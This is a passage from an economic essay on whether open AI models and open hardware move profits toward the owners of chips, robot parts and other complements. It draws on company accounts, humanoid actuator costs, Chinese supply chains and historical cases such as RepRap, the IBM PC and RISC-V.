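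Many of Taboga's complements are not physical. They include a supplier's liability for failures, records of customers' past conversations, and the trouble of moving to another supplier. He notes that this trouble does not always stop customers from leaving. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If his reading is right, it supports the claim that profits move to whoever owns the rest of the service, but it gives less evidence on whether they move to chipmakers.

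Taboga's design can't prove his reading, and he doesn't claim that it does. Both windows fell in an earnings season, when company results move share prices. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. He reports raw price changes without trying to separate out the effect of the releases. A standard event study would first estimate how each share usually moves with the market and count only the departure from that, which matters for a share as volatile as Nvidia's. He chose the R1 window because commentators said that was when prices reacted, so it was bound to contain a large fall. It also covers one day of trading, while the K3 window covers two.

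Another weakness is that Zhipu and MiniMax have no price in the first column, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hit them just as hard. The shift in losses from chipmakers to rival laboratories matters most for the argument, but the evidence for it comes partly from companies that appear in only one of the two episodes.

Diversification could also explain why the large Chinese companies did well. If AI models made up only 2% of Alibaba's value, a 35% loss in that business would lower its shares by 0.7%, which is how far they fell. The share price doesn't show whether Alibaba's cloud business protected it or its online shops diluted the loss. Alphabet also fits the theory poorly. It owns data centres, designs its own accelerators and reaches billions of people, but it fell 6.5%, more than Nvidia or OpenAI's futures.

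Nvidia's shares fell after both releases, whereas the robot monopolist in the earlier example gained when the software became free. In that example, each job still took one robot. R1 seemed to show that a job might take far fewer chips, which could easily outweigh the benefit of a free complement. Investors may also have been wrong. Taboga notes that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. He sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it so much cheaper to use that total consumption rises. But closed models were growing quickly in the same period, so attributing the increase to R1 would require more evidence.

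### Nvidia's profit and Anthropic's loss

The companies' accounts show more directly than share prices who is earning the money now. Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion for its third quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) puts Nvidia's operating income at $77.5 billion. It also reports that the US securities regulator is investigating Nvidia's accounting and that the company's shares fell about 13% after the results.

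Nvidia sells to nearly all the laboratories and clouds, so its accounts reflect spending across the whole industry, whereas Anthropic is one laboratory among several. Anthropic's operating loss also includes the cost of training its next models, so it may be selling answers for more than they cost to produce, as Patel's estimate of its earnings per megawatt suggests. Still, the gap between the two companies' results is enormous. The reason Anthropic gave for its loss fits a market in which the owners of computing capacity can charge a high price to anyone who needs it at short notice.

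These figures show that accelerators are scarce and that Nvidia and TSMC can charge for the scarcity. They don't prove the sceptics' fourth premise, that the owners of physical parts capture what the software's owner gives up, because Anthropic keeps its weights private and chip profits grew this large while the leading models were closed. Testing the premise would require comparing Nvidia's profits with what they would have been had DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others kept their weights private, and nobody has a good way of doing so.

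The accounts show that openness could move only a limited amount of profit. In the robot example, the software seller and the robot maker began with equal profits, and the release moved the seller's profit to the robot maker. In 2026, most of the profit had already gone to the hardware side. A wave of free models could take from Anthropic or OpenAI mainly the margin on each answer they sell, which currently pays for training. Users would get that margin if hosts could easily obtain more accelerators. If ASML is right that its machines will fall short of demand until at least 2028, hosts will bid against one another for a limited supply, and more of the margin will go to whoever already owns the accelerators.

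## Robot bodies: motors, gears and hands

A robot's control software runs on a single small computer, so it needs far fewer chips than a chatbot that answers thousands of people at once. Most of a robot's cost is in its body, especially its joints. A full-sized *humanoid*, a robot with two arms and roughly human proportions, has 28 to 44 joints, according to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026), and each joint needs its own actuator.

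### What is inside a joint

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, whereas a robot's elbow has to turn slowly and lift things. A *reducer* is a set of gears that trades speed for torque. Suppose a motor turns 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 1 newton-metre, about enough to hold up 100 grams at the end of a one-metre arm. Through a 100:1 reducer, the joint turns 30 times a minute and, ignoring friction, can hold 10 kilograms at the same distance. An *encoder* measures the joint's angle, and the drive electronics adjust the motor's current, often a thousand or more times a second.

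Arm joints usually contain a *strain-wave gear*, or harmonic drive. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth around its outside, and the plug presses those teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, the cup slips back two teeth with every turn of the motor, so the motor turns 200 ÷ 2 = 100 times to turn the joint once. The gear is compact and has almost no play, but the cup bends twice per motor turn, or 360,000 times an hour at 3,000 turns a minute, and must do so for years without cracking. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* explains that making such gears takes dedicated tools and very precise measurement, and that customers test a new supplier for a long time before relying on it. Output therefore can't grow as fast as in electronics.

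Legs need lower gear ratios than arms because they hit the ground at every step. A high-ratio gear is hard to turn from the outside, so its teeth take the shock, while a low-ratio gear lets the motor turn with the impact. The typical ratios in humanoid.guide's study are 50:1 to 160:1 for arms and 5:1 to 10:1 for legs. A low ratio also lets software estimate the force on a joint from the motor's current, which is one of the few cases where software can replace a part. A stiff arm joint may need a separate sensor costing about $1,000.

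In Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, *planetary roller screws* move some joints by lengthening and shortening rods. Small threaded rollers between a nut and a threaded shaft spread the load over many lines of contact, so a slim screw can push with a force equal to the weight of several hundred kilograms. All the threads have to match closely, and the thread inside the nut is hard to grind because the tool must fit through the hole. McKinsey considers roller screws a worse bottleneck than strain-wave gears because few companies make them, delivery is slow and substitutes are limited. According to humanoid.guide, capacity for a single manufacturing operation limits the supply, and whoever controls that capacity will control who can supply humanoid legs.

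Robot hands need many tiny motors. Tesla's latest pair of hands has 50 actuators, compared with 28 in the rest of the body. Designers favour *coreless* motors, which can start and stop quickly because their windings contain no iron. Three companies, Maxon of Switzerland, Faulhaber of Germany and Portescap of the United States, have more than 70% of the world market, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

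A robot maker can buy most of these parts, but seldom a finished actuator that suits its design. Carmakers can order an engine from a supplier, but McKinsey finds no equivalent for humanoids, so most makers design their own joints. Elon Musk said of Optimus that "there is no existing supply chain", according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), while the market research firm Counterpoint Research describes a well-established supply chain. Musk and Counterpoint are probably talking about different things. Car-parts companies are expanding capacity for Tesla, but mostly to make new parts.

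### What free software takes off the bill

The table below shows McKinsey's breakdown of the cost of a humanoid's parts. The last column applies those shares to a robot with $46,000 of parts, an estimate for an earlier Optimus in RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026).

| Part | Share of the parts bill | In a $46,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $18,400–27,600 |
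| Sensors | 10–20% | $4,600–9,200 |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | $4,600–6,900 |
| Frame and other structure | 5–10% | $2,300–4,600 |
| Battery | 5–10% | $2,300–4,600 |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. A 2025 study summarized in RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) put the actuators' share above 30% for models with five-fingered hands, powerful chips and good sensors, and above 50% for some basic models without such hands.

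Software has no line in the table because copying it into another robot costs nothing. Buyers pay for it through the difference between the robot's price and the cost of making it. The accounts of Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoids and four-legged robots, give an idea of how much. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports revenue of 665 million yuan, research spending of 127 million and net profit of 113 million for the third quarter of 2026. *宇树上市首份季报* (Z Finance, 2026) puts the gross margin at 50.58%. So out of every 100 yuan customers paid, about 49 went to making the product, 19 to research, 17 to profit, and most of the rest to selling and administration.

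If free software made all of Unitree's research unnecessary, the company could cut its prices by about a fifth and earn the same profit. The real saving would be smaller, because the 19 yuan also pays for designing new robots. But buyers may value software at more than it costs, since a robot that can't do a useful job is worth little to a factory, however good its hardware is. A free program that made robots useful would greatly increase demand for robot bodies.

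Some humanoids cost less to build than McKinsey's range of $30,000 to $150,000 for parts. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and earned 868 million yuan from them, or about $22,000 each. With a gross margin of around 60%, the average robot cost roughly $9,000 to make. Most of these were probably the small G1, which Unitree sells mainly to researchers and schools. Counterpoint Research estimates that the new Optimus costs more than $60,000 to build. Scarce gears and screws are therefore mainly a problem for large robots meant for heavy work.

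### Many companies, one country

McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* estimates where the world's capacity for some of these parts lies:

| Part | China | Next largest | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets in motors | 90% | Japan 3%, United States 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | Japan 25%, Germany 20% | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | Japan 30%, Germany 15% | 15% |
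| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | Japan 20%, South Korea 15% | 35% |

China Daily's *Global robot supply chains remain deeply interwoven* (2026) cites a McKinsey figure of 35% for China's share of motor capacity. China has so much capacity because its large electric-car industry uses many of the same parts. Except in magnets, more than half of the capacity is outside China.

These shares are by country and don't measure how many suppliers each country has. The parts with the fewest makers have traditionally come from Japan and Europe. McKinsey names the Japanese companies Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco among the main producers of strain-wave gears, and the Swedish company SKF among those of roller screws. Cheung (2025) told a US congressional commission that Chinese industrial plans had called for breakthroughs in reducers and servo motors because the country relied on foreign technology.

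Chinese companies such as Leaderdrive then entered the market for strain-wave gears, after the original patents had expired. According to humanoid.guide, the price of one gear fell from 35,000 yuan in 2020 to 15,000 in 2024, and the industry's target is 1,500. Humanoid makers can't be paying these prices for every joint, because 20 gears at 15,000 yuan would cost over $40,000, almost as much as all the parts of the earlier Optimus. Still, prices have clearly fallen, and within a few years competitors took away much of the advantage that a few companies had held.

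The sceptics' fourth premise, about capture, depends on this difference between companies and countries. In the earlier arithmetic, robot makers captured less of the developer's income as more of them competed, even if they were all in one country. If a dozen Chinese companies make bearings and none is short of capacity, a buyer in Brazil gets a competitive price.

A government, however, can act for all of its country's suppliers at once. RoboHorizon cites an analysis that the parts for the earlier Optimus would cost $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Chinese suppliers could therefore add up to $85,000 to the price of a robot's parts before Tesla would save money by buying elsewhere. Competing suppliers can't collect that money, because each would undercut the others, but a state could collect some of it by taxing or licensing exports, or could block exports entirely.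 These figures are second-hand, and suppliers in other countries would probably charge less if they had large orders. Still, the gap suggests that Beijing could hold considerable power over the industry even if profits were low throughout it.

### Who makes the robots

Most working robots are factory arms that weld, lift and sort, rather than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, including 354,000 (59%) in China. The United States came second with almost 38,500.

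Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, about a third of the world total. They first overtook foreign suppliers at home in 2024, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that their share of the home market then fell from 57% to 55%, because foreign suppliers' installations there grew by 27% while those of Chinese manufacturers grew by 15%. China thus dominates the use of industrial robots far more than their manufacture. Chinese factories would be well placed to gain from free control software, whoever made their robots.

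The humanoid market is much smaller and more lopsided. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

| Maker | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | about 9,700 | 43% |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 31% |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5% |
| UBTECH | about 1,000 | 4.4% |
| Leju Robotics | 650 | 2.9% |

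All five are Chinese. American companies ship few humanoids. In 2025 Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred at most, according to Fortune (2026).

Estimates of humanoid shipments vary. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the same six months and gave AgiBot a 35% share, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a total of about 19,100. IDC also attributes 77.9% of shipments to China, but that seems to be the share of robots sold there, whereas TechNode's 97% is the share made by Chinese companies. Forbes found that Counterpoint and another firm, Smart Analytics Global, rank the same five companies in the same order.

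Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Counterpoint's shares give about 2,900, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US antitrust guidelines. The humanoid market is therefore concentrated in two companies as well as in one country.

Even so, the leaders' position looks insecure. Unitree's prospectus ranked it first in the world for 2025, but AgiBot overtook it within six months. Unitree's 2025 gross margin of 60.13% was higher than ASML's latest, but Unitree has several direct rivals and its margin has been shrinking. Z Finance reports that it fell from 58.42% to 50.58% in the first three quarters of 2026. Third-quarter revenue rose 70% from a year earlier, while profit fell 17%. 胡 notes that the prices of some models are falling, though a change in product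 mix could explain part of the decline.

A margin of 50% is still high. Unitree's earlier margin was well above those of its listed Chinese rivals, which KrASIA puts at about 30% for UBTECH and 43% for Dobot (Cheng, *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?*). Unitree evidently has some advantage that others haven't copied. On this evidence, robot makers earn rents, but competition is reducing them faster than it has for accelerator makers.

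A large share of humanoid sales also doesn't give a company much influence over the economy yet. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and recording training data accounted for more than 60% of shipments. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%, or roughly 1,100 robots.

### Open robot software and unfamiliar bodies

Free software was common in robotics long before open-weight AI was. The Robot Operating System (ROS), which dates from 2007, is a collection of programs and conventions that let a robot's cameras, planning software and motors exchange messages, so a laboratory can replace one component without rewriting the others. LeRobot, which Hugging Face launched in 2024, adds tools for training robots from recorded demonstrations, along with shared recordings and trained models. Nvidia's GR00T models take camera images and a written instruction and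 produce the movements a humanoid robot needs to carry it out.

Openness helps less here than it does for language models, because a robot model doesn't work equally well on every machine. A language model produces text on any computer, but a robot model produces commands for particular joints, so a robot with 31 joints needs a different set of commands from one with 28. Arms of different lengths also need different movements to reach the same cup. GR00T deals with this by combining one large shared network with small input and output layers for each type of body, and those layers need training on data from that body.

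Training a model on many robot bodies helps. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 types of robot, most of them single arms. A model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that several laboratories had developed for their own robots, but those robots were among the 22. The developers of OpenVLA, an open robot model released in 2024, warned users not to expect it to work on a type of robot missing from its training data, and advised them to record new demonstrations and train the model further.

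Newer models probably need less data to adapt to a new robot, but a user who switches robots still keeps only part of what they built. They have the weights and can change them without permission, yet they must pay people to operate the new robot while it records examples, then pay for more training. A company with 500 robots from one maker therefore has a reason to buy the 501st from the same maker, even if the software is free. In Teece's terms, adapting the software to a robot body makes the two more cospecialized.

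McKinsey reports that makers also tightly control their *firmware*, the programs built into the joints and controllers, and that the industry has no standard control unit like the one in a car. A researcher may therefore be able to use an open model to choose where a robot's hand should go, but still depend on closed firmware to control how the elbow moves it there.

### Nvidia's open humanoid

On 1 June, NVIDIA (2026) announced a reference design for a humanoid robot. A reference design is a tested combination of parts and software that other people can build on. The body is a Unitree H2 Plus, which is nearly six feet tall, weighs 150 pounds and can move in 31 independent ways. Two five-fingered hands from Sharpa each add 22 more, for a total of 75. The computer is NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, and the GR00T models and development software are open.

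According to the announcement, researchers get an open software stack "without requiring proprietary platforms", but the body, the hands and the computer each come from a single company. A laboratory can read and change the program that moves the fingers, and it keeps control of its own data and logs. It still has to buy the hands from Sharpa and the whole robot from Unitree, which plans to start selling it in late 2026.

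This still helps laboratories. Stanford, ETH Zurich, the research institute Ai2 and the University of California, San Diego plan to use the robot. Because they will have the same machine, one group can run another's program without first retraining it for a different body, which should make results easier to check. Steve Cousins, who directs the Stanford Robotics Center, says students will be able to create, compare and share robot behaviours on it. Sharing a robot avoids much of the problem of adapting software, but it also makes one company's robot the standard.

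Nvidia and Unitree each provide what the other lacks. In China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, the robotics professor Wang Tianmiao points out that Nvidia doesn't need to build a cheap body from scratch, and Unitree doesn't need to recreate Nvidia's processors and software. But Nvidia has more alternatives than robot makers do. It can support other bodies, and the founder of Galbot told the newspaper that Nvidia had also bought his company's robots for experiments. McKinsey says most robot makers buy ready-made AI modules, most prominently Nvidia's Jetson series, although Qualcomm has launched a rival and Tesla adapts its own.

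Computing makes up only 10–15% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so Nvidia may earn less from each robot than the makers of its joints do together. Nvidia's influence could still be greater than its share of the income, because it maintains the GR00T models and decides which robots they support first. For example, it plans a separate workflow for Unitree's G1. Anyone may adapt GR00T to another robot, but they would have to do the work themselves.

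The computer's limits also keep robot models fairly small. Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what Kimi K3's weights occupy at four bits each. It can draw 130 watts, and the battery supplies an average of about 320 watts over its three hours. A user who has adapted a model can therefore run it without a data centre, and no cloud company can cut off the robot's access to it, but training the next version still takes accelerators.

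Unitree supplies bodies for other companies' software, but it is also developing its own robot models. It has assigned 2.02 billion yuan to this work, nearly half of the money from its share sale, according to 胡. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, calls it the company's largest use of money and staff. The decision makes sense if every robot maker can get free models, because a free model then gives Unitree no advantage over AgiBot. But the work is expensive. In the first nine months of 2026, Unitree's research and selling costs rose by 327 million yuan from a year earlier, while its gross profit rose by about 284 million. Some of the income that the sceptics would expect a robot maker to keep is instead being spent on computing.

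### Pollen's $399 duck

Microduck is a two-legged robot, 25 centimetres tall, made by Pollen Robotics, a French company that Hugging Face bought in 2025. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is selling a $399 robot duck with open-source software* describes how it walks, roller-skates and picks up socks with its beak. Owners can download all of its software, train new skills in a simulator and load them onto the robot. Pollen published the code months before the first deliveries, which it hopes to make before Christmas 2026.

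Microduck's mechanical and electronic design files are closed, and Pollen has no plans to publish them. In its press kit, Pollen asks reporters not to call Microduck open-source hardware. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, nevertheless described it as an "open-source robot", and many buyers will probably assume that this includes the hardware.

Chinese factories make Microduck, a $399 legged robot, and its processor comes from the Chinese company Rockchip. The processor has one gigabyte of memory, so the model that controls the legs must be tiny, but it still updates the robot's movements 50 times a second. Neither accelerators nor precision gears are a bottleneck for a robot this small. Even if the whole price went on its 15 motors, they would cost less than $27 each. However, Microduck can lift only about 100 grams.

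Pollen has also given Microduck few autonomous behaviours. Pollen's Santiago Pavon says the company expects the community to add them, and it wants owners to build navigation, voice recognition and better grasping. If they do, each improvement will make Microduck more attractive, and only Pollen sells it. This is the complement strategy again, on a small scale and with unpaid programmers. The owners benefit too, since they can use one another's work for free, and nothing stops them from adapting it to a competitor's robot.

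If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, for which The Information reported a price of $12.9 billion, it will also own Pollen. Nvidia could then change what Pollen sells next or stop making Microduck, but it could not withdraw the published software. If production stopped and a Microduck's leg broke, its owner would still have all the code that makes it walk, but would have to find a spare leg or measure the broken one and make a copy.

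## Opening the hardware designs as well

If Pollen had published Microduck's mechanical design, an owner could print a new leg on a home 3D printer if one broke. A replacement motor would be harder to make, because few people have the equipment to wind tiny coils and cut tiny gears. Making one would also cost far more than buying a factory-made motor for $27 or less.

Making a physical part cheaply takes a design, the tools and skill to follow it, and enough volume. Suppose a mould for a plastic leg costs $20,000 and each leg uses 50 cents' worth of plastic. A company that makes 100 legs pays $200.50 for each, while one that makes 100,000 pays 70 cents. Publishing the design removes a bottleneck only if the design was what other people lacked. It doesn't give them the mould or the sales that would justify buying one.

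### RepRap and MakerBot

Most desktop 3D printers melt a plastic thread, or *filament*, and lay it down in layers. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, put the idea for the RepRap printer online in February 2004. The cheapest commercial machine then cost about €30,000, according to RepRap's website. Bowyer gave away the design of a printer that could make many of its own parts. He chose standard components for the rest so that people could buy them cheaply almost anywhere. In May 2008 one RepRap made a full set of the printable parts for another. Bowyer and his colleagues later estimated that people had built about 2,500 machines in a year and a half.

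The design helped so much because everything else was already cheap and easy to find, but patents still held the printers back. Josef Prusa, who began by improving the RepRap and now runs the Czech printer company Prusa Research, wrote in a 2023 company post that open development could take off only after several patents of the American manufacturer Stratasys expired in 2014.

MakerBot, co-founded by an early RepRap member, sold open printers until 2012. It then withheld the design of the body of its new Replicator 2 and the code for its user interface. Its chief executive, Bre Pettis, explained the decision in a talk the following week. He showed a copy of the previous model on sale through the Chinese marketplace Alibaba for about half the price, and admitted that MakerBot's own licences allowed such copies. He also said that sharing the new body's design would not help hobbyists, because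 nobody could make the coated steel body without a factory.

Together, his two points explain why openness became less attractive to MakerBot. Anyone with a printer can use the drawings for a plastic bracket, but drawings for a steel body mainly help companies that can already shape steel cheaply, which were MakerBot's competitors.

Closing the design didn't keep MakerBot ahead for long. *Why is Open Source Hardware Not Working for 3D Printers?* (Make:) recounts that Stratasys bought MakerBot about a year later, and that MakerBot merged with the Dutch company Ultimaker in 2022. Weinberg (2023) complains that companies which retreat from open hardware describe real problems, such as cheap clones and subsidised rivals, but never explain how secrecy would solve them. MakerBot's history supports this complaint, though nobody knows how the company would have done if it had stayed open.

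### Prusa and Bambu Lab

Prusa kept his designs open for another decade. His company, Prusa Research, has about 1,100 employees and gets 90% of its parts from Europe, according to *Make:* magazine. In 2023 it held back the electronics plans for a new printer. Prusa objected to exact clones, and to companies that used other people's work without crediting or contributing to it. In July 2025 he declared open hardware in desktop 3D printing dead, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Open hardware desktop 3D printing is dead'*.

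By then Prusa was more worried about patents than clones. Four Chinese printer companies had raised their patent applications from 40 in 2019 to 650 in 2022, according to figures he presented. Nobody is supposed to be able to patent a design that someone else has already published, but a patent examiner may miss the earlier publication. Prusa says that challenging each patent costs thousands of dollars and takes months or years. Prusa Research describes the case of a designer known as Soozafone, who had published a popular printable figure under an open licence. Another company obtained a US design patent on it, demanded more than $10,000 a year from people selling copies, and sent a takedown notice against Soozafone's original upload. Prusa is paying for the challenge to the patent.

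In December 2025 Prusa Research published the frame designs of its latest printers under its own new licence. Owners may study and modify the designs, make spare parts, and build whole printers for use in their own business, but they can't sell the printers without permission. The company has also begun filing patents. Mitchell (2026), in *Open Community License v1*, calls it an unusual non-commercial licence and considers "open" and "community" overused marketing words. The licence still gives printer owners much of what they need, including the ability to repair a machine if Prusa Research closes, but it denies the designs to competitors that could make the printers in large numbers.

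Bambu Lab, a company in Shenzhen, took the market with printers that were never open. Its first, the X1, came out in May 2022 and made fast, multicoloured printing easy for beginners. Ronacher (2023) points out that Bambu built its software on PrusaSlicer, an open program that turns a 3D model into instructions for the printer. The licence required Bambu to keep its version open too, but the printers' designs and firmware stayed closed. Prusa Research had 13 people working on PrusaSlicer, so it was paying for software that helped a competitor sell hardware.

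Chinese companies made more than 90% of the 3D printers under $2,500 shipped in 2025, and Bambu alone had 37%, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026). CONTEXT's *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) puts the top four companies' share at 88% in the first quarter of 2026.

Cheap manufacturing alone didn't decide which Chinese company won. According to Cheng's *Creality’s Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat*, Creality came to lead the market by selling printers at roughly half the price of comparable Western ones, and it shipped 4.4 million from 2020 to 2024. But Bambu overtook it in 2024, with 29% of units and 35.5% of sales by value, against Creality's 16.9% and 11.2%, which implies that the average Bambu printer sold for nearly twice as much as the average Creality.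 In 2025 Creality had a gross margin of 31% and made a small loss. Cheng attributes Bambu's lead to speed, ease of use and software. Leading brands also try to keep customers through their own sites for sharing printable models.

Openness is also hard to blame for the move to China. Prusa compares 3D printing with solar panels, where Chinese companies copied the original inventions and then, with subsidies and tax breaks, drove out nearly all their competitors. Solar manufacturers had not given their designs away. Some people also doubt that the printer patents are mostly spam. One reader of Hackaday's *Josef Prusa Warns Open Hardware 3D Printing Is Dead* (2025) noted that economists often use patents to measure innovation, and thought many of Bambu's were probably genuine. CONTEXT says that almost all the new ideas in cheap printers now come from China.

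Users did very well. Another Hackaday reader, who had started with a RepRap kit, was delighted with the nozzle on a $170 printer. Businesses around the world now run "print farms", rooms full of Chinese printers that make goods close to their customers. Enthusiasts can still build a Voron, a published design using only standard parts, so nobody has to accept Bambu's terms. A Voron probably costs a little more than a factory-made printer and takes more tinkering. Few buyers want to build a printer, so the Voron probably puts little pressure on Bambu's prices.

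### The IBM PC

IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981. To get it to market quickly, IBM used parts that other companies already made, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. It also published a technical manual with the circuit diagrams and the complete code of the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and lets the operating system reach the keyboard, screen and disks.

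Any electronics company could buy the same parts, but copyright protected the BIOS code. Compaq got round this with a "clean room". One group of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote down what it did, and another group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from that description. Compaq sold $111 million worth of computers in 1983, its first year of sales. From 1984 other manufacturers didn't need a clean room of their own, because Phoenix Technologies sold them a compatible BIOS.

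IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new line of computers that used a patented connection for add-on cards. It wanted royalties from anyone who copied the connection. Compaq and eight other manufacturers responded with a standard of their own, and most buyers kept to machines that worked with their existing cards. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

Assembling PCs became a business with many competitors and thin margins, but the operating system and the processor remained hard to replace. Microsoft had kept the right to sell its operating system to every manufacturer. Intel became a bottleneck more gradually. IBM had insisted on a second supplier for the processor, so Intel licensed its designs to other chipmakers, including AMD. When Intel introduced the 386 processor in 1985, it refused to share the design, and AMD could not sell a compatible chip until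 1991.

The companies' annual reports for 1999 show the result. Dell, one of the most successful PC makers, kept 8% of its revenue as profit. Intel kept 25% and Microsoft 39%.

In the PC industry, opening one layer moved profit to the owners of others, as the sceptics argue. But the example undermines the emphasis on physical parts, because the most profitable company, Microsoft, sold software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Copyright protected Microsoft, as did the thousands of programs that ran only on its system. In an AI industry with open models, a company could hold an equivalent position by owning other software, such as the tools that connect models to Nvidia's chips.

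Buyers gained from the clones too, because competition among assemblers cut prices and buyers could change brands without replacing their programs. But they still depended on Microsoft whichever brand they bought.

### The Open Compute Project

Facebook had a different motive for opening its designs. It used a huge number of servers but sold none, so it had no hardware sales for a clone to undercut. In 2011 it published the designs of its servers and the data centre that housed them, and set up the Open Compute Project so that other companies could use and improve them. By 2015 Facebook had reported saving $2 billion over three years through the project and related efficiency work.

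Taiwanese companies such as Quanta and Wistron already built servers for the big American brands, and shared designs helped them sell directly to large customers. The table combines annual figures from Circuits Assembly with quarterly ones from *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

| | 2012 | 2013 | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
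|---|---|---|---|---|
| World server revenue | $52.0 billion | $49.7 billion | $109.4 billion | $166.3 billion |
| Contract makers selling direct | 3.4% | 5.7% | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| HP (later HPE) | 27.2% | 26.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Dell | 15.5% | 16.6% | 7.7% | 13.4% |

The open designs can't explain all of this shift, because Google and Amazon also bought directly from contract makers using secret designs. According to IT Jungle (2013), nearly 80% of the contract makers' direct sales in the third quarter of 2013 were in the United States, mostly to Google, Amazon, Facebook and Rackspace. In that quarter contract makers had 14.4% of the world's server shipments but only 6.5% of revenue, so their average server cost less than half the market average, partly because these machines were plainer. But the buyers had enough engineers to specify what they wanted and placed orders large enough to be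 worthwhile for a factory.

The project has since grown far beyond Facebook. Open Compute Project's *Updated Market Studies Show OCP Community Impact Is Accelerating Propelled by AI!* (2025) cites an estimate that customers spent $132 billion in 2025 on equipment that followed the project's specifications, and a forecast of $295 billion in 2029. Not all of this equipment is open hardware in RepRap's sense, because a product can be labeled "OCP Accepted" for complying with a shared specification even if nobody has published its design files.

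Branded companies have recently regained some market share. Dell's server revenue rose 165% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the contract makers' direct sales rose 35%. Stolarski and colleagues find that smaller cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses now account for more of the demand. Many of these buyers probably want a supplier to choose the configuration, install it and repair it. The open designs are just as available to them as to Facebook, but less useful.

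Shared designs have not made AI servers cheap either. The average price of a server with graphics processors rose from about $118,600 to $170,200 in that year, while the number sold fell by 10.8%. Manufacturers mainly blamed the cost of memory and the rationing of components. Any company can copy an open server rack design, but it still has to obtain the memory and accelerators.

### RISC-V

Every processor has an *instruction set*, the list of basic operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program prepared for one instruction set won't run directly on a processor that uses another. Intel and AMD control the instruction set in most PCs, and Arm charges fees and royalties for the one in nearly all phones. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began work on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use for free.

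RISC-V opens less of a chip's design than its supporters sometimes suggest. It is an instruction set, which specifies what a processor must do, and engineers still have to design circuits that do it quickly. Some publish their circuits, but many companies keep theirs private. Nvidia estimated that it would ship about a billion RISC-V cores in 2024 as small controllers inside its own products. It can use them without paying a royalty on each one, and its accelerators remain as proprietary as before.

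RISC-V removes one company's power to refuse a licence. The non-profit that maintains it moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried that American trade policy might restrict their access. But the move couldn't guarantee that factories would make members' chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer of RISC-V processors, after a chip that Sophgo had ordered turned up in a Huawei accelerator. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

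RISC-V's free instruction set makes it easier to enter the market for simple chips, because many older factories can make them. Chinese companies sell RISC-V microcontrollers, tiny computers for toys and appliances, for about ten cents each. Designers of the most advanced processors still have to compete for capacity at TSMC and the few other foundries that can make them.

### Who owns an open hardware community

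Arduino, an Italian company, sells small circuit boards that beginners use to control lights, sensors and motors. It publishes the designs, and Chinese manufacturers have long sold cheaper copies. Massimo Banzi, one of its founders, said in 2025 that he would not choose an open hardware licence again.

Clones bothered Banzi less than a dispute inside the company. Another member of the original team claimed ownership of the whole project, and a costly three-year legal fight followed. The settlement gave Banzi six months to raise enough money to buy the other side out, which he did with help from Arm and other investors. The two sides were fighting over the company and the name that customers trusted, since anyone could use the designs.

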